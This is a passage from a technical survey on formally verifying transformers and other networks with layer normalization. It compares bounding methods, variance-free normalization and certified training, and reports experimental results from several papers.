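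The way the formula is written can substantially affect the bounds that general-purpose software computes. According to its documentation, auto_LiRPA derives bounds from the computational graph, PyTorch's record of the operations a network performs, so it can give different bounds for two graphs of the same function.

S_i still depends on x_i, because every centred entry contains the mean. *Certified* bounds don't require this dependence to remain, and one more rearrangement removes it. Let V_i be the sum of squared distances of the other n − 1 entries from their own mean. Splitting the total into V_i and the contribution of x_i gives nσ² = c_i² n/(n − 1) + V_i, and so, for positive c_i,

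y_i = 1/√(1/(n − 1) + (V_i/n + ε)/c_i²).

V_i doesn't depend on x_i, so solving the earlier one-variable problem over the other n − 1 ranges gives its exact minimum. At r = 0.5 the minimum is 4.5, reached at m = −1, which lowers the upper bound on y₁ to 1.56.

A lower bound on y₁ needs an upper bound on V₁, whose exact maximum is again hard to compute when the ranges are unequal. But V₁ never exceeds the sum of squared distances from any fixed number m, so the verifier can pick an m and add up the largest possible squared distances. With m = −1 the total is 12.75, so y₁ is at least 1.02.

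| Bound on y₁ | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained intervals | [0.77, 2.34] | [0.41, 4.24] | [0, 1,897] |
| Exact range of the variance | [0.84, 2.08] | [0.47, 3.18] | [0, 8.49] |
| c₁ written once, with S₁ | [0.90, 1.71] | [0.51, 1.90] | [0, 2.00] |
| c₁ written once, with V₁ | [1.02, 1.56] | [0.64, 1.67] | [0, 1.73] |
| True range | [1.09, 1.53] | [0.82, 1.65] | [0, 1.73] |

The bound is still loose because it ignores the link between c₁ and V₁. The largest c₁, 3.75, requires the other entries to be 0.5, −1.5 and −3.5, and V₁ is then 8, not 4.5.

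### What always holds for the outputs

Let z_i = c_i/D be the output before the scale γ_i and shift β_i. For every input, the z_i sum to 0 and their squares sum to nσ²/(σ² + ε), which is n without the stabilizer ε and slightly less with it. A verifier can use both facts without extra computation, however loose its input ranges are.

For any weights a_i with average ā, these two facts imply

|Σ a_i z_i| ≤ √n · √(Σ (a_i − ā)²).

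Subtracting ā from every weight doesn't change the weighted sum, because the z_i add up to 0, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the limit. With weights (1, 0, 0, 0) the limit is √3, which is the ceiling √(n − 1) from the discussion of the explosion. With weights (1, 1, 1, 0) it is also √3, because z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = −z₄. For these weights, using only the sum of squares would give 2√3 ≈ 3.46.

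A single output reaches the ceiling only when ε is 0 and all the other entries are equal. This first becomes possible at r = 2, with the input (5, −1, −1, −1), so the true maximum there is 1.73. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* shows that the root mean square of all the outputs, including the shift, never exceeds the largest |γ_i| plus the largest |β_i|.

Softmax outputs satisfy a similar constraint, since they always add up to 1. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024), a verifier for networks that read text in photographs, uses this constraint to tighten its softmax bounds.

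In a wide layer the ceiling on a single output is as weak as RMSNorm's limit of √n.

### The exact range of one output

To decide whether y_i can reach a positive value t, the verifier looks for an input in the box with

c_i ≥ tD.

D is the length of a vector whose entries, c_j/√n and √ε, are affine in x, so D is convex. Since c_i is affine, the inputs that satisfy the inequality form a convex set. Checking whether a convex set meets a box is tractable, so bisection on t can find the largest possible output to any accuracy.

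There is a quicker way for a box. Raising x_i never lowers y_i, so x_i goes to its upper end. The derivative with respect to any other entry x_j is positive if x_j is below

m* = μ − D²/c_i

and negative if it is above. At the best input, every other entry is therefore as close to m* as its range allows, and the verifier only has to search over one number. At r = 0.5 it finds m* = −1.5 and the input (3.5, 0.5, −1.5, −2.5), with mean 0 and variance 5.25. The output there is 3.5/√5.25 = √(7/3) ≈ 1.53.

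The verifier can prove this maximum without relying on the search. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound, with weights proportional to the centred entries at that input, gives

√(7/3) · D ≥ (3.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ − 2.5x₄)/6.

Subtracting c₁ = 0.75x₁ − 0.25(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) from both sides leaves

√(7/3) · D − c₁ ≥ (−x₁ + 2x₂ − x₄)/6.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 3.5, x₂ = 0.5 and x₄ = −2.5, where it is 0. So c₁ ≤ √(7/3) · D on the whole box. The argument still works if the search stops early, but t must then be slightly larger.

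For the lower bound, the smallest output occurs at a corner if c_i is positive throughout the box. This is because the inputs with y_i ≥ t again form a convex set, and a convex set that contains every corner of a box contains the whole box. When all ranges have the same width, the verifier sets x_i to its lower end, then tries setting the k largest of the other entries to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends, for each k from 0 to n − 1. At r = 0.5 the four candidates give 1.34, 1.15, 1.09 and 1.17, so the minimum is 1.09, at (2.5, 1.5, −0.5, −3.5).

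Widths inside a network are usually unequal, so the partition problem arises again. A verifier would then fall back on the bound based on V_i. If c_i can be negative, the minimum of y_i is again easy to compute, because it is minus the maximum of −y_i, and finding that maximum is a convex problem.

In a wide layer, only the convex method accounts for the numerator and denominator reaching their extremes at different inputs. For an entry equal to s among thousands of normally distributed ones, with r = s/2, chained intervals give an upper bound of about 5.2. Using the exact minimum variance reduces it to 3.1, while the true maximum is about 2.4. Writing c_i once gains almost nothing here, because a single entry barely affects the variance.

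A program can sort the endpoints once, store running totals, and then evaluate each trial value of m with a binary search. Computing the exact upper bounds on all n outputs then takes little more than the sorting time multiplied by the number of trial values per output.

### Linearizing the layer

A verifier can also replace the layer by its tangent at x₀ and bound the error. Leaving γ aside, the matrix of derivatives is

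J = (1/D)(I − 11ᵀ/n − zzᵀ/n),

where 1 is the vector of ones and z is the vector of normalized outputs. At x₀ its first row is (0.3, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2)/√5. The tangent at r = 0.5 therefore puts y₁ in 1.34 ± 0.22, or [1.12, 1.57]. The true minimum is 1.09, so the tangent without an error term is unsound.

One sound version bounds the slope over the whole box. Each row of J has length at most √(1 − 1/n)/D, and no input is further than r√n from x₀, so an output changes by at most

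r√(n − 1)/D_min,

with D_min the exact smallest denominator. At r = 0.5 this gives [0.86, 1.82], and at r = 2 the upper bound is 6.24. In a wide layer the factor √(n − 1) makes the bound very loose. Adding up the absolute values of a row suits a box better, because the sum is at most (2 + |z_i|)/D and doesn't grow with n.

A second-order error term is smaller for small r. Zhang and colleagues give its size as proportional to the squared distance from the centre divided by σ³. But multiplying all inputs by a constant leaves the output unchanged (apart from the effect of ε), so the factor of proportionality must grow with the centred entries. For a given distance, the error therefore scales with 1/σ².

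The denominator matters even more when a verifier multiplies slopes through a network. For a transformer layer that normalizes before each of its two sublayers, *Exact Attention Sensitivity* proves a limit of the form

(1 + L_norm L_att)(1 + L_norm L_ff),

where the three constants limit the slopes of normalization, attention and the feed-forward part. With the global value of L_norm, which is 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1, and the other two constants set to 1, the limit is about 100,000 per layer. If the variance stays above 0.5, L_norm is only 1.41 and the limit is 5.8.

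### Why exact ranges are not enough

Shao and colleagues build their verifier on DeepPoly, which stores numeric lower and upper bounds for each unit alongside its affine bounds. The backward pass substitutes only the affine bounds, so tighter numeric bounds help only where a later step uses them to set its own affine bounds, as ReLU does.

The exact ranges at r = 0.5 are [1.09, 1.53] for y₁ and [0.12, 0.73] for y₂. If the margin is 2.1 − y₁ − y₂, the proof fails because these ranges allow y₁ + y₂ to reach 2.26. But y₁ is largest at the lower end of x₂'s range and y₂ is largest at the upper end, so the true range of the sum is [1.60, 1.94], about a third as wide as the range from adding the two ranges.

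The convex method applies directly to the sum, because (c₁ + c₂)/D has the same form as a single output, and it gives the exact maximum of 1.94. But this maximum is a constant, so the backward pass stops at this layer and can't use what the earlier layers imply about how the x_i vary together.

The proof of the maximum also supplies an affine bound. With t = √(7/3), it showed that c₁ − tD ≤ ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) = (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₄)/6 is never positive on the box. Dividing by D and then replacing D by its largest value D_max gives

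y₁ ≤ t + ℓ(x)/D_max.

At r = 0.5, D_max is √7.25 ≈ 2.69, so y₁ ≤ 1.53 + (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₄)/16.2. This plane touches y₁ at its true maximum and falls to 1.41 at x₀, where y₁ is 1.34.

Adding this plane to the corresponding one for y₂ limits the sum to 2.08, just enough to prove the margin positive. Building one plane for the sum is better still:

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.941 + (−3x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₃ + 3x₄)/91.6,

whose maximum over the box is 1.94. In a backward pass the coefficients of the outputs are already known when the calculation reaches the normalization, so the verifier can treat the whole combination at once. It then has to search over two numbers instead of one, separately for each margin or unit it is bounding. The plane also needs the combination to be positive somewhere in the box, and it flattens when D_max is much larger than the typical D. How much it would gain over a deep network is an open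 question.

### Constrained polynomial zonotopes

Zhang and colleagues avoid separate ranges by using polynomial zonotopes, sets whose noise terms may multiply one another. Products such as the attention scores therefore need no approximation as long as no normalization comes before them. A constrained polynomial zonotope also includes equations that the noise terms must satisfy, and these equations stay valid under affine maps, sums and products.

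Two of the identities they keep come from the transformer itself. Attention weights add up to 1, which they encode as an equation, and layer normalization outputs average zero and have a fixed sum of squares. In the calculation, they linearize the normalization, put the error into independent noise terms, and shrink those terms wherever an output would exceed the limit of √(n − 1).

To separate the effects, they measured the average width of the output bounds for a small two-layer transformer with eight entries per position, on three inputs:

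| Method | r = 0.01 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Polynomial zonotope, no constraints | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| With the layer normalization constraint | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| With the softmax constraint | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| With both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The normalization constraint has no effect at the smallest radius and keeps the bound from exploding at the largest. At r = 0.02, using both constraints gave a looser bound than using the softmax constraint alone, so adding a constraint doesn't always tighten the final bound.

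Widths that stay near 8 while r doubles probably reflect the ceiling more than the input set. The pattern is clearer in a model with 128 entries, where the width was 233.1 at r = 0.01 and 234.3 at r = 0.1. These widths are about a fifth of the interval width, but they barely depend on how far the inputs can move.

On a four-layer test network at r = 0.005, passing such sets through the network layer by layer certified 12.5% of attention queries in the third layer and none in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues instead linearize all earlier layers together at x₀, keep the largest columns of the derivative matrix, and put everything else into one error term per text position. This raised the rates to 95% and 85% and cut the running time per radius from about 1,040 to 45 seconds.

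They applied the method to BERT-tiny, a two-layer classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. For attention, a certificate proves that a head keeps giving its largest weight to the same position. The comparison column shows how often random sampling and a gradient-based attack failed to change that position, which is an upper limit on how often any sound method could certify it.

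| Attention in | r | Certified | Attack failed | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

These radii are small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-word substitution.

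They also certified final outputs. At r = 0.002, they certified BERT-tiny's sentiment label on 95 of 100 inputs, at 0.7 seconds each. For GPT-2 small, they certified 98% of next-word predictions at r = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, at about 22 seconds each. The paper's main results list 90% at the largest radius, but that figure covers only the 20 most likely words, not the whole vocabulary of 50,257. GPT-2 medium took about 2,700 seconds per input for a single attention layer.

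The first-layer results use closed-form bounds, but the results for later layers and final outputs depend on sampling. A sound error term for the linearization requires the largest change in the derivatives over the whole input set. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by taking the largest change among 30 sampled points, adding a correction and multiplying by a safety factor of 1.5. The sampled maximum may be well below the true one, so the certificate is strong evidence but not a proof.

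For GPT-2's final outputs, the method also uses a sampled limit on how far the last hidden vector can move, taken from 20 points. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified two predictions that an attack then changed, which Zhang and colleagues call a soundness violation. Raising the factor to 2 removed both cases but lowered the certified share at r = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. After that, no attack contradicted a certificate in 450 pairs of input and radius, but they had tuned the factor on cases from the same experiment, which weakens this evidence.

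Another reason for caution is that the results for the four-layer network appear inconsistent. In its fourth layer, at r = 0.005, the method certified 85% of 40 attention queries, but the attack failed on only 80%. Unless the figures contain an error or the two columns count different queries, the attack found counterexamples for at least two certified queries.

A closed-form error term, built from limits on the slope of each layer, can serve as a fallback. On the four-layer network it ranged from 1.15 to 249, and the sampled term was never more than 1.33% of it. The sampled term may still be below the true error, although Zhang and colleagues take the small ratio as support for the sampling. The fallback uses slope limits between 9.4 and 25.7 for whole layers. A single layer normalization with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ near 1 has a global slope limit of 316, so the smaller figures presumably rely on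 the variance staying well above zero. A sound fallback would have to prove this for the whole input set.

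## What is gained and lost by removing the division?

To get guarantees for standard layer normalization, a verifier has to prove that the variance stays away from zero over the whole input set. The network's designer can remove the need for that proof by deleting the division. Variance-free layer normalization keeps only the centring and the learned scale and shift:

y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) + β_i.

This formula is affine, so linear bounds and zonotopes pass through it without loss, and an engineer can fold it into the next affine layer. Folding tightens interval bounds more here than it does with batch normalization, because centring mixes the entries instead of scaling each one separately. For example, if the next layer adds up the four centred entries of x₀ = (3, 1, −1, −3), the sum is always 0. At r = 0.5 each centred entry has a half-width of 0.75, so layer-by-layer intervals give [−3, 3],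 while intervals on the folded matrix give exactly 0.

Setting γ = 1/√5 and β = 0 makes the variance-free layer agree with the standard one at x₀. The ranges of y₁ are then:

| r | Standard, chained intervals | Standard, true range | Variance-free, exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.77, 2.34] | [1.09, 1.53] | [1.01, 1.68] |
| 1 | [0.41, 4.24] | [0.82, 1.65] | [0.67, 2.01] |
| 2 | [0, 1,897] | [0, 1.73] | [0, 2.68] |
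| 10 | [−3,795, 5,692] | [−1.73, 1.73] | [−5.37, 8.05] |

The variance-free range is exact, and its width grows in proportion to r. But it is wider than the true range of the standard layer at every radius, because a large c₁ raises the standard layer's denominator, which limits the output, and the variance-free layer has no such limit. The modified layer is therefore easier to bound, but its actual output can vary more. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a whole network.

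### The experiment with sentiment classifiers

Shi and colleagues introduced the variance-free form for verification and tested it in an appendix to their 2020 paper. They trained small transformers with standard layer normalization, no normalization, or the variance-free form on two sentiment data sets, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). An attacker may change one word's vector. The certified radius is the largest Euclidean length up to which the verifier proves that no such change alters the label. They averaged this radius over word positions and ten test sentences.

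| Data and layers | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Distance to nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| Yelp, 1 | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.91 |
| Yelp, 1 | Variance-free | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.01 |
| Yelp, 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| Yelp, 2 | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.04 |
| Yelp, 2 | Variance-free | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.10 |
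| SST, 1 | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 |
| SST, 1 | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.63 |
| SST, 1 | Variance-free | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.66 |
| SST, 2 | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 |
| SST, 2 | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.61 |
| SST, 2 | Variance-free | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.63 |

With one layer, removing the division raises the certified radius about 25-fold on Yelp and 35-fold on SST. With two layers, it raises the radius between 60-fold and 130-fold. The standard radii have only one significant digit, so a more precise figure isn't possible.

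Removing the division probably lowers accuracy slightly. Yelp's test set has 38,000 reviews, so the half-point drop at two layers amounts to about 190 reviews, which is hard to explain by the random choice of test reviews alone. The one-point gain on SST is only 18 of 1,821 test sentences and could well be noise. Training the same network twice can also produce differences of this size.

Centring by itself does little here. The networks with no normalization at all have nearly the same radii and accuracies as the variance-free ones.

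The last column is an upper bound on the true radius. Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a substitute and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the label. For the one-layer standard network on Yelp, the true radius lies between 0.019 and 15.4, a factor of about 800, compared with a factor of about 2 for the variance-free network. The certified radius of 0.019 is therefore not evidence that the standard network is fragile.

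Shi and colleagues attribute the small radius to loose bounds, because many centred entries have ranges that contain 0. The layer's arithmetic makes this very plausible, but the table isn't proof, because the search covered only the vectors of real words. A vector belonging to no word might change the label at a much shorter distance. A gradient-based search over arbitrary vectors would have narrowed the gap.

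The absolute radii are also hard to compare, because each network learns its own scale for the word vectors. With standard normalization directly after the embedding, for example, multiplying every input vector by 10 leaves the network's outputs practically unchanged but makes every radius 10 times as large. The ratio of the certified radius to the distance to the nearest label-changing word doesn't depend on this scale. On Yelp, that ratio rises from 0.13% to 48% with one layer and from 0.016% to 14% with two.

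Even this share needs some caution. In the one-layer standard network on Yelp, the nearest label-changing word is 15.1 away at the most sensitive position and 15.4 away on average. In the variance-free network, these distances are 0.70 and 1.01. The distance in the standard network hardly depends on the position, so it probably reflects the general spacing of the word vectors more than the classifier's robustness.

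Bounds still loosen with depth after the division is removed. A third layer further lowers the average certified radius of the variance-free networks, to 0.072 on Yelp and 0.173 on SST. The remaining looseness comes from the other nonlinear operations, mainly the products and the softmax inside attention.

### Exact verification of a small transformer

Loose bounds don't affect the final answer when a verifier solves the problem exactly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) applies exact verification to a transformer that warns of lane departures. The transformer's input is ten time steps of 14 measurements each, such as the car's speed and its distance from the lane centre. It predicts whether the car will leave the lane, on which side, and when.

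They replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function whose weights also add up to 1. They then compared standard layer normalization, a variance-free version and no layer normalization. A timing prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.1 seconds.

| Normalization | Direction, 1 layer | Timing, 1 layer | Direction, 2 layers | Timing, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.01% | 87.24% | 98.50% | 91.49% |
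| Variance-free | 98.31% | 88.46% | 98.52% | 91.39% |
| None | 98.34% | 90.38% | 98.54% | 92.31% |

The network without normalization has the best figure in every column. With softmax, the three forms have closer results, and the standard form predicts timing best with two layers. These networks are tiny, with two attention heads of width 4, so they have little need for normalization. The result may not hold for deeper networks, which are harder to train.

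Liao and colleagues verified only the one-layer, variance-free version, and let the attacker change only the last time step. Even so, the optimization problem had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. The solver took 2,367 seconds on average over five inputs, and 223 seconds after they added two methods for narrowing the ranges.

The standard form would also fit into such a problem. For D = √(σ² + ε), the equations D² = σ² + ε and y_i D = c_i are quadratic, and the solver already handles quadratic constraints for attention. The division mainly makes an exact verifier slower, because a small variance widens the ranges of the variables and a solver needs narrow ranges to rule out cases quickly. Liao and colleagues dropped the division for this reason.

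An exact method can also show that a network really is fragile. At a radius of 0.01, measured as the sum of absolute changes, Liao and colleagues proved robustness for all 100 tested cases with ordinary feed-forward networks, but for only 69 of 100 with the variance-free transformers. Without a matching result for the standard form, we cannot tell whether removing the division contributed to the lower count.

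### Removing normalization from a language model

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 layer normalizations from a larger network, the size of GPT-2 small, that already had a piecewise-linear activation function and sparsemax in place of softmax. Starting from the trained network, Somani replaced the layers one after another, over 5,000 further training steps, with versions whose standard deviation is a fixed number. Each replacement was then folded into the next affine layer.

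Prediction loss on held-out web text rose from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This is an increase of about 0.9% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. On a second text collection, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 52.5. Somani warns that this was a single run and that the extra training steps may explain part of the improvement.

Somani also designed a division-free replacement, BandNorm. It centres the entries, splits them into a positive and a negative part, keeps the total size of each part within limits, and centres the result again. Every step is piecewise linear. A network trained from scratch with BandNorm reached a loss of 3.3180, compared with 3.1340 for the ordinary baseline, so its perplexity was about 20% higher. The two drops in performance aren't strictly comparable, because the BandNorm network never had ordinary normalization, while the other network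 had it for most of its training. But they suggest that normalization matters more for training a language model than for running it afterwards.

BandNorm was also harder to verify than no normalization. In a test on a network with about 8,000 parameters, the verifier gave up whenever a perturbation could push BandNorm from one linear piece to another. This happened on 64 of 128 inputs per task, even at a perturbation radius of 0.001, although no perturbation changed a decision. A retrained network without normalization passed at every radius tested, up to 0.01. On one five-connection test circuit, removing BandNorm cut the number of logical statements per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000.

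Removing normalization didn't make the whole language model verifiable. Attention still multiplies two varying vectors of width 768, and Somani found the resulting formulas intractable. The final proof covers a circuit, a small part of the network isolated by setting everything else to zero. The circuit decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. A short program that can be checked by hand replaces the circuit's one attention head, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts.

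The robustness part of that proof perturbs the vector just before the output scores, so it covers only one affine step. If u_y and u_t are the weight vectors for the correct and the competing token, the certified radius is exactly

margin / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Over the 1,280 prompts it ranges from 0.0151 to 0.0364. These are radii inside the network, and they don't limit how much the text may change.

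### The last division costs almost nothing

For this last step a verifier doesn't need to remove the division at all. Write z_i = c_i/D for the normalized entries. The margin between two output scores then has the form Σ a_i z_i + b, where the a_i combine γ with the difference of the score weights and b collects the constants. Multiplying by D, which is always positive, doesn't change the sign:

D · margin = Σ a_i c_i + bD.

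If b is 0, the right-hand side is affine in x and the verifier can find its exact minimum. Otherwise it can use the fact that D moves by at most r when every entry moves by at most r. With ā as the average of the a_i and D₀ as the denominator at x₀, the decision is safe for every

r < D₀ · margin(x₀) / (Σ |a_i − ā| + |b|).

In the example, the margin is y₁ − y₂, with γ = 1 and β = 0. Then D times the margin is x₁ − x₂, which is 2 at x₀ and can shrink by up to 2r. The margin is therefore positive for every r below 1, and at r = 1 the two entries can become equal. Bounding y₁ and y₂ separately with chained intervals proves the margin positive only up to about r = 0.37.

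This works because nothing nonlinear follows the last normalization. Earlier normalizations feed attention and activation functions, where the size of the normalized values matters as well as the sign of a difference between them.

### What the division protects

The division also limits how sensitive attention can become. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* finds that the sensitivity of an attention layer is directly related to the norm of its input, which it offers as a theoretical explanation of why transformers need layer normalization.

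A small example shows how quickly the effect grows. Let three text positions hold the single numbers a, t and −t, with every weight matrix equal to 1. Attention at the first position weighs the three values by eᵃ², eᵃᵗ and e⁻ᵃᵗ (the exponents are a², at and −at), so its output is

(a·eᵃ² + t·eᵃᵗ − t·e⁻ᵃᵗ) / (eᵃ² + eᵃᵗ + e⁻ᵃᵗ).

At a = 0 the derivative with respect to a is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10, and has no upper limit as t grows. Standard normalization before attention limits the length of the whole input vector, apart from the effect of γ and β, so t cannot grow like this. With variance-free normalization, any growth in earlier layers reaches the attention scores and affects each score twice, because a score multiplies two vectors that both grow.

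Removing the division therefore involves a trade-off for anyone who wants a Lipschitz bound, a proven limit on the slope of the whole network. Centring never lengthens a vector, so the slope of a variance-free layer is at most the largest |γ_i|. The standard layer's limit is 316 times as large when ε = 10⁻⁵. But the smaller limit helps little if attention has no finite slope limit of its own. The designer then has to limit the size of attention's inputs in some other way, for example with feed-forward layers that never enlarge a difference between two inputs. The analysis of attention sensitivity points to this combination.

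Another possibility is to pass each entry through a bounded curve, such as

y_i = γ_i tanh(αx_i) + β_i,

with a learned α. Each output then depends on one input only, so intervals give its exact range. With γ = 2, α = 0.27 and β = 0, the first output is 1.34 at x₀, as in the standard layer. Its range is [0.53, 1.75] at r = 2, and it never exceeds 2 at any radius. Linear bounds for tanh have existed for years, and a chord and a tangent suffice unless the input range contains 0. In that case Shi and colleagues draw each line through one endpoint of the curve and make it touch the curve on the other side of 0, finding the point by binary search.

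The tanh version loses scale invariance. Multiplying x₀ by 10 leaves the first two standard outputs at 1.34 and 0.45, but the corresponding tanh outputs become 2.00 and 1.98, so the difference between them nearly disappears. Training therefore has to keep the inputs in the range where tanh has not saturated.

### Which form verifiers assume

Most published results for complete transformers come from networks without the division:

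| Work | Year | Networks | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 2020 | Sentiment classifiers, 1 to 3 layers | Variance-free, with the standard form only in the comparison above |
| Liao and colleagues | 2022 | Lane-departure warning, 1 layer | Variance-free |
| Transformers in the verification competition | 2025 | Two small image classifiers | Batch normalization |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Sentiment classifiers, 1 to 6 layers | Variance-free |
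| Somani | 2026 | Circuit in a GPT-2-size model | None |
| Ataei | 2026 | Attention heads of GPT-2 small | Standard, but outside the perturbed part |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small and medium | Standard, with sampled error terms after the first layer |

Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, but they mention using the variance-free form only for the other eight models. Those eight trained well at moderate depth. With one to six layers, their accuracy stayed between 82.3% and 83.2% on SST and between 91.2% and 91.4% on Yelp.

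The 28-fold gain reported by Bonaert and colleagues doesn't show how well zonotopes work on the standard form. In their abstract, they describe softmax and the dot product as the challenging operations and don't mention normalization.

Readers should therefore check the normalization before comparing certified radii. In the experiment on Yelp and SST, changing the normalization had a far larger effect than the best gain Liu and colleagues got from a better verifier, which was 3.6-fold.

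### Does the certificate apply to the network in use?

One objection is that a certificate for a modified network proves nothing about the network people actually run. Shi and colleagues trained their standard and variance-free classifiers separately, so the two have different weights and may fail on different inputs. Somani acknowledges this limit, describing the verified object as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model".

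The usual reply is to deploy the modified network. This is reasonable for a new classifier, since dropping the division lowered accuracy by at most half a point in the experiments above. It is less convincing for a language model already in use. Somani needed about 1.3 billion tokens of further training to remove the division from a model the size of GPT-2 small, and measured quality afterwards only by perplexity. A model with almost the same perplexity can still behave differently on particular tasks, so its owner would have to repeat every other evaluation.

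A proof can also connect the two networks, at least for one layer. Suppose the modified layer divides by a fixed number s where the original divides by D. Then

c_i/s = (c_i/D)(D/s),

so before the shift β_i each output changes by the relative amount |D/s − 1|. If a verifier proves that D stays within 5% of s over the whole input set, it can treat the original layer as the affine one plus an error of at most 5% of the original layer's output before β_i. In the example at r = 0.5, D lies between 1.80 and 2.69, so with s = √5 the error is up to about 20%. It shrinks in proportion as r does, because D moves by at most r.

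These errors feed into one another through a deep network, and a verifier has to propagate them like any other looseness in its bounds. It also has to bound D at every layer of the original network, which removing the division was supposed to avoid. The connection is therefore most useful where the denominator provably varies little, and almost useless on input sets where the variance can approach zero.

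## How does normalization affect certified training?

A designer can also keep the architecture and train the weights to make the bounds tight. Certified training does this by computing sound bounds at every training step and minimizing a loss that depends on them. Batch normalization is now standard in certified training. Its mean and variance aren't fixed until training ends, so the training code must specify which inputs are used to compute them.

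### One training step

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss at the inputs themselves. IBP training applies the same loss to the worst margins that interval bounds allow. If m_k is the lower bound on the margin against wrong class k, then

robust loss = ln(1 + Σ_k exp(−m_k)).

The loss is near 0 when every m_k is well above 0, and it grows about linearly as the worst m_k becomes negative. With batch normalization, one step on a mini-batch goes like this:

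1. Run the clean inputs through the network. At each normalization layer, compute the mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B of the clean values.
2. Run the intervals through the same network, starting from x₀ ± r. An affine layer turns the radius ρ into |W|ρ. The normalization shifts and scales the centre with μ_B and σ_B, and multiplies the radius by |γ|/σ_B.
3. Compute the m_k and the loss, then update the weights, γ and β by gradient descent.

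Training usually starts at r = 0 and raises r to its target over many passes through the data (epochs), a phase called warmup.

For the unit z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 from the folding example, the batch of inputs (0, 0.5), (0.25, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1) gives clean values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so μ_B and σ_B are both 0.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. At r = 0.1, each z can move by up to 0.3, which becomes 0.6 after normalization. For the first two inputs, the normalized range is [−1.6, −0.4], where ReLU always outputs 0 and the unit is inactive. For the other two, it is [0.4, 1.6], where ReLU changes nothing and the unit is active. Without normalization, the range for the first two inputs would be [−0.3, 0.3], and the unit would be unstable, meaning that its input can change sign.

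The resulting loss is a sound bound for a network whose statistics are fixed at μ_B and σ_B. The finished network uses stored statistics instead, so any guarantee must come from new bounds that a verifier computes after training.

### Which inputs supply the mean and variance

In the example, the statistics could come from the clean inputs, from inputs altered by an attack, or from the interval endpoints. If the attack moves each z by 0.3 towards the other group, the values become 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7.

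| Source of the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized clean values | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | ±1 | 0.6 |
| Attacked inputs | 0.5 | 0.2 | ±2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower and upper bounds together | 0.5 | 0.58 | ±0.86 | 0.51 |

The radius is 0.6 times the clean value in every row, so the choice doesn't change how loose the bounds are relative to the signal. It does change the scale that later layers receive and how well training matches the finished network.

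Certified training usually computes normalization statistics from clean inputs. Shi and colleagues do this in their 2021 paper on short warmup, following earlier implementations by Wong and colleagues (2018) and the auto_LiRPA developers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training, call clean statistics the best practice so far.

Many recent methods run an attack at every training step. Computing the normalization statistics from the attacked inputs is circular, because the attack needs a network with fixed statistics and its result would then change them. Mao and colleagues set the statistics once per batch and use them for the attack, the bounds and the ordinary loss.

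*SHIELD* (2025), a defence for networks that learn tasks one after another, puts the lower and upper bounds into one array and computes the mean and variance over all of it. If the intervals in the batch have centres a_j and radii ρ_j, this variance is

variance of the a_j + average of ρ_j².

The second term keeps the root mean square of the output radii from exceeding |γ|, however large r is. At r = 1, the example's output radius is 0.99 with these statistics and 6 with clean ones. But the normalized clean values also shrink, from ±1 to ±0.16, so the bounds separate the two groups no better. These statistics also depend on r, so they change throughout warmup.

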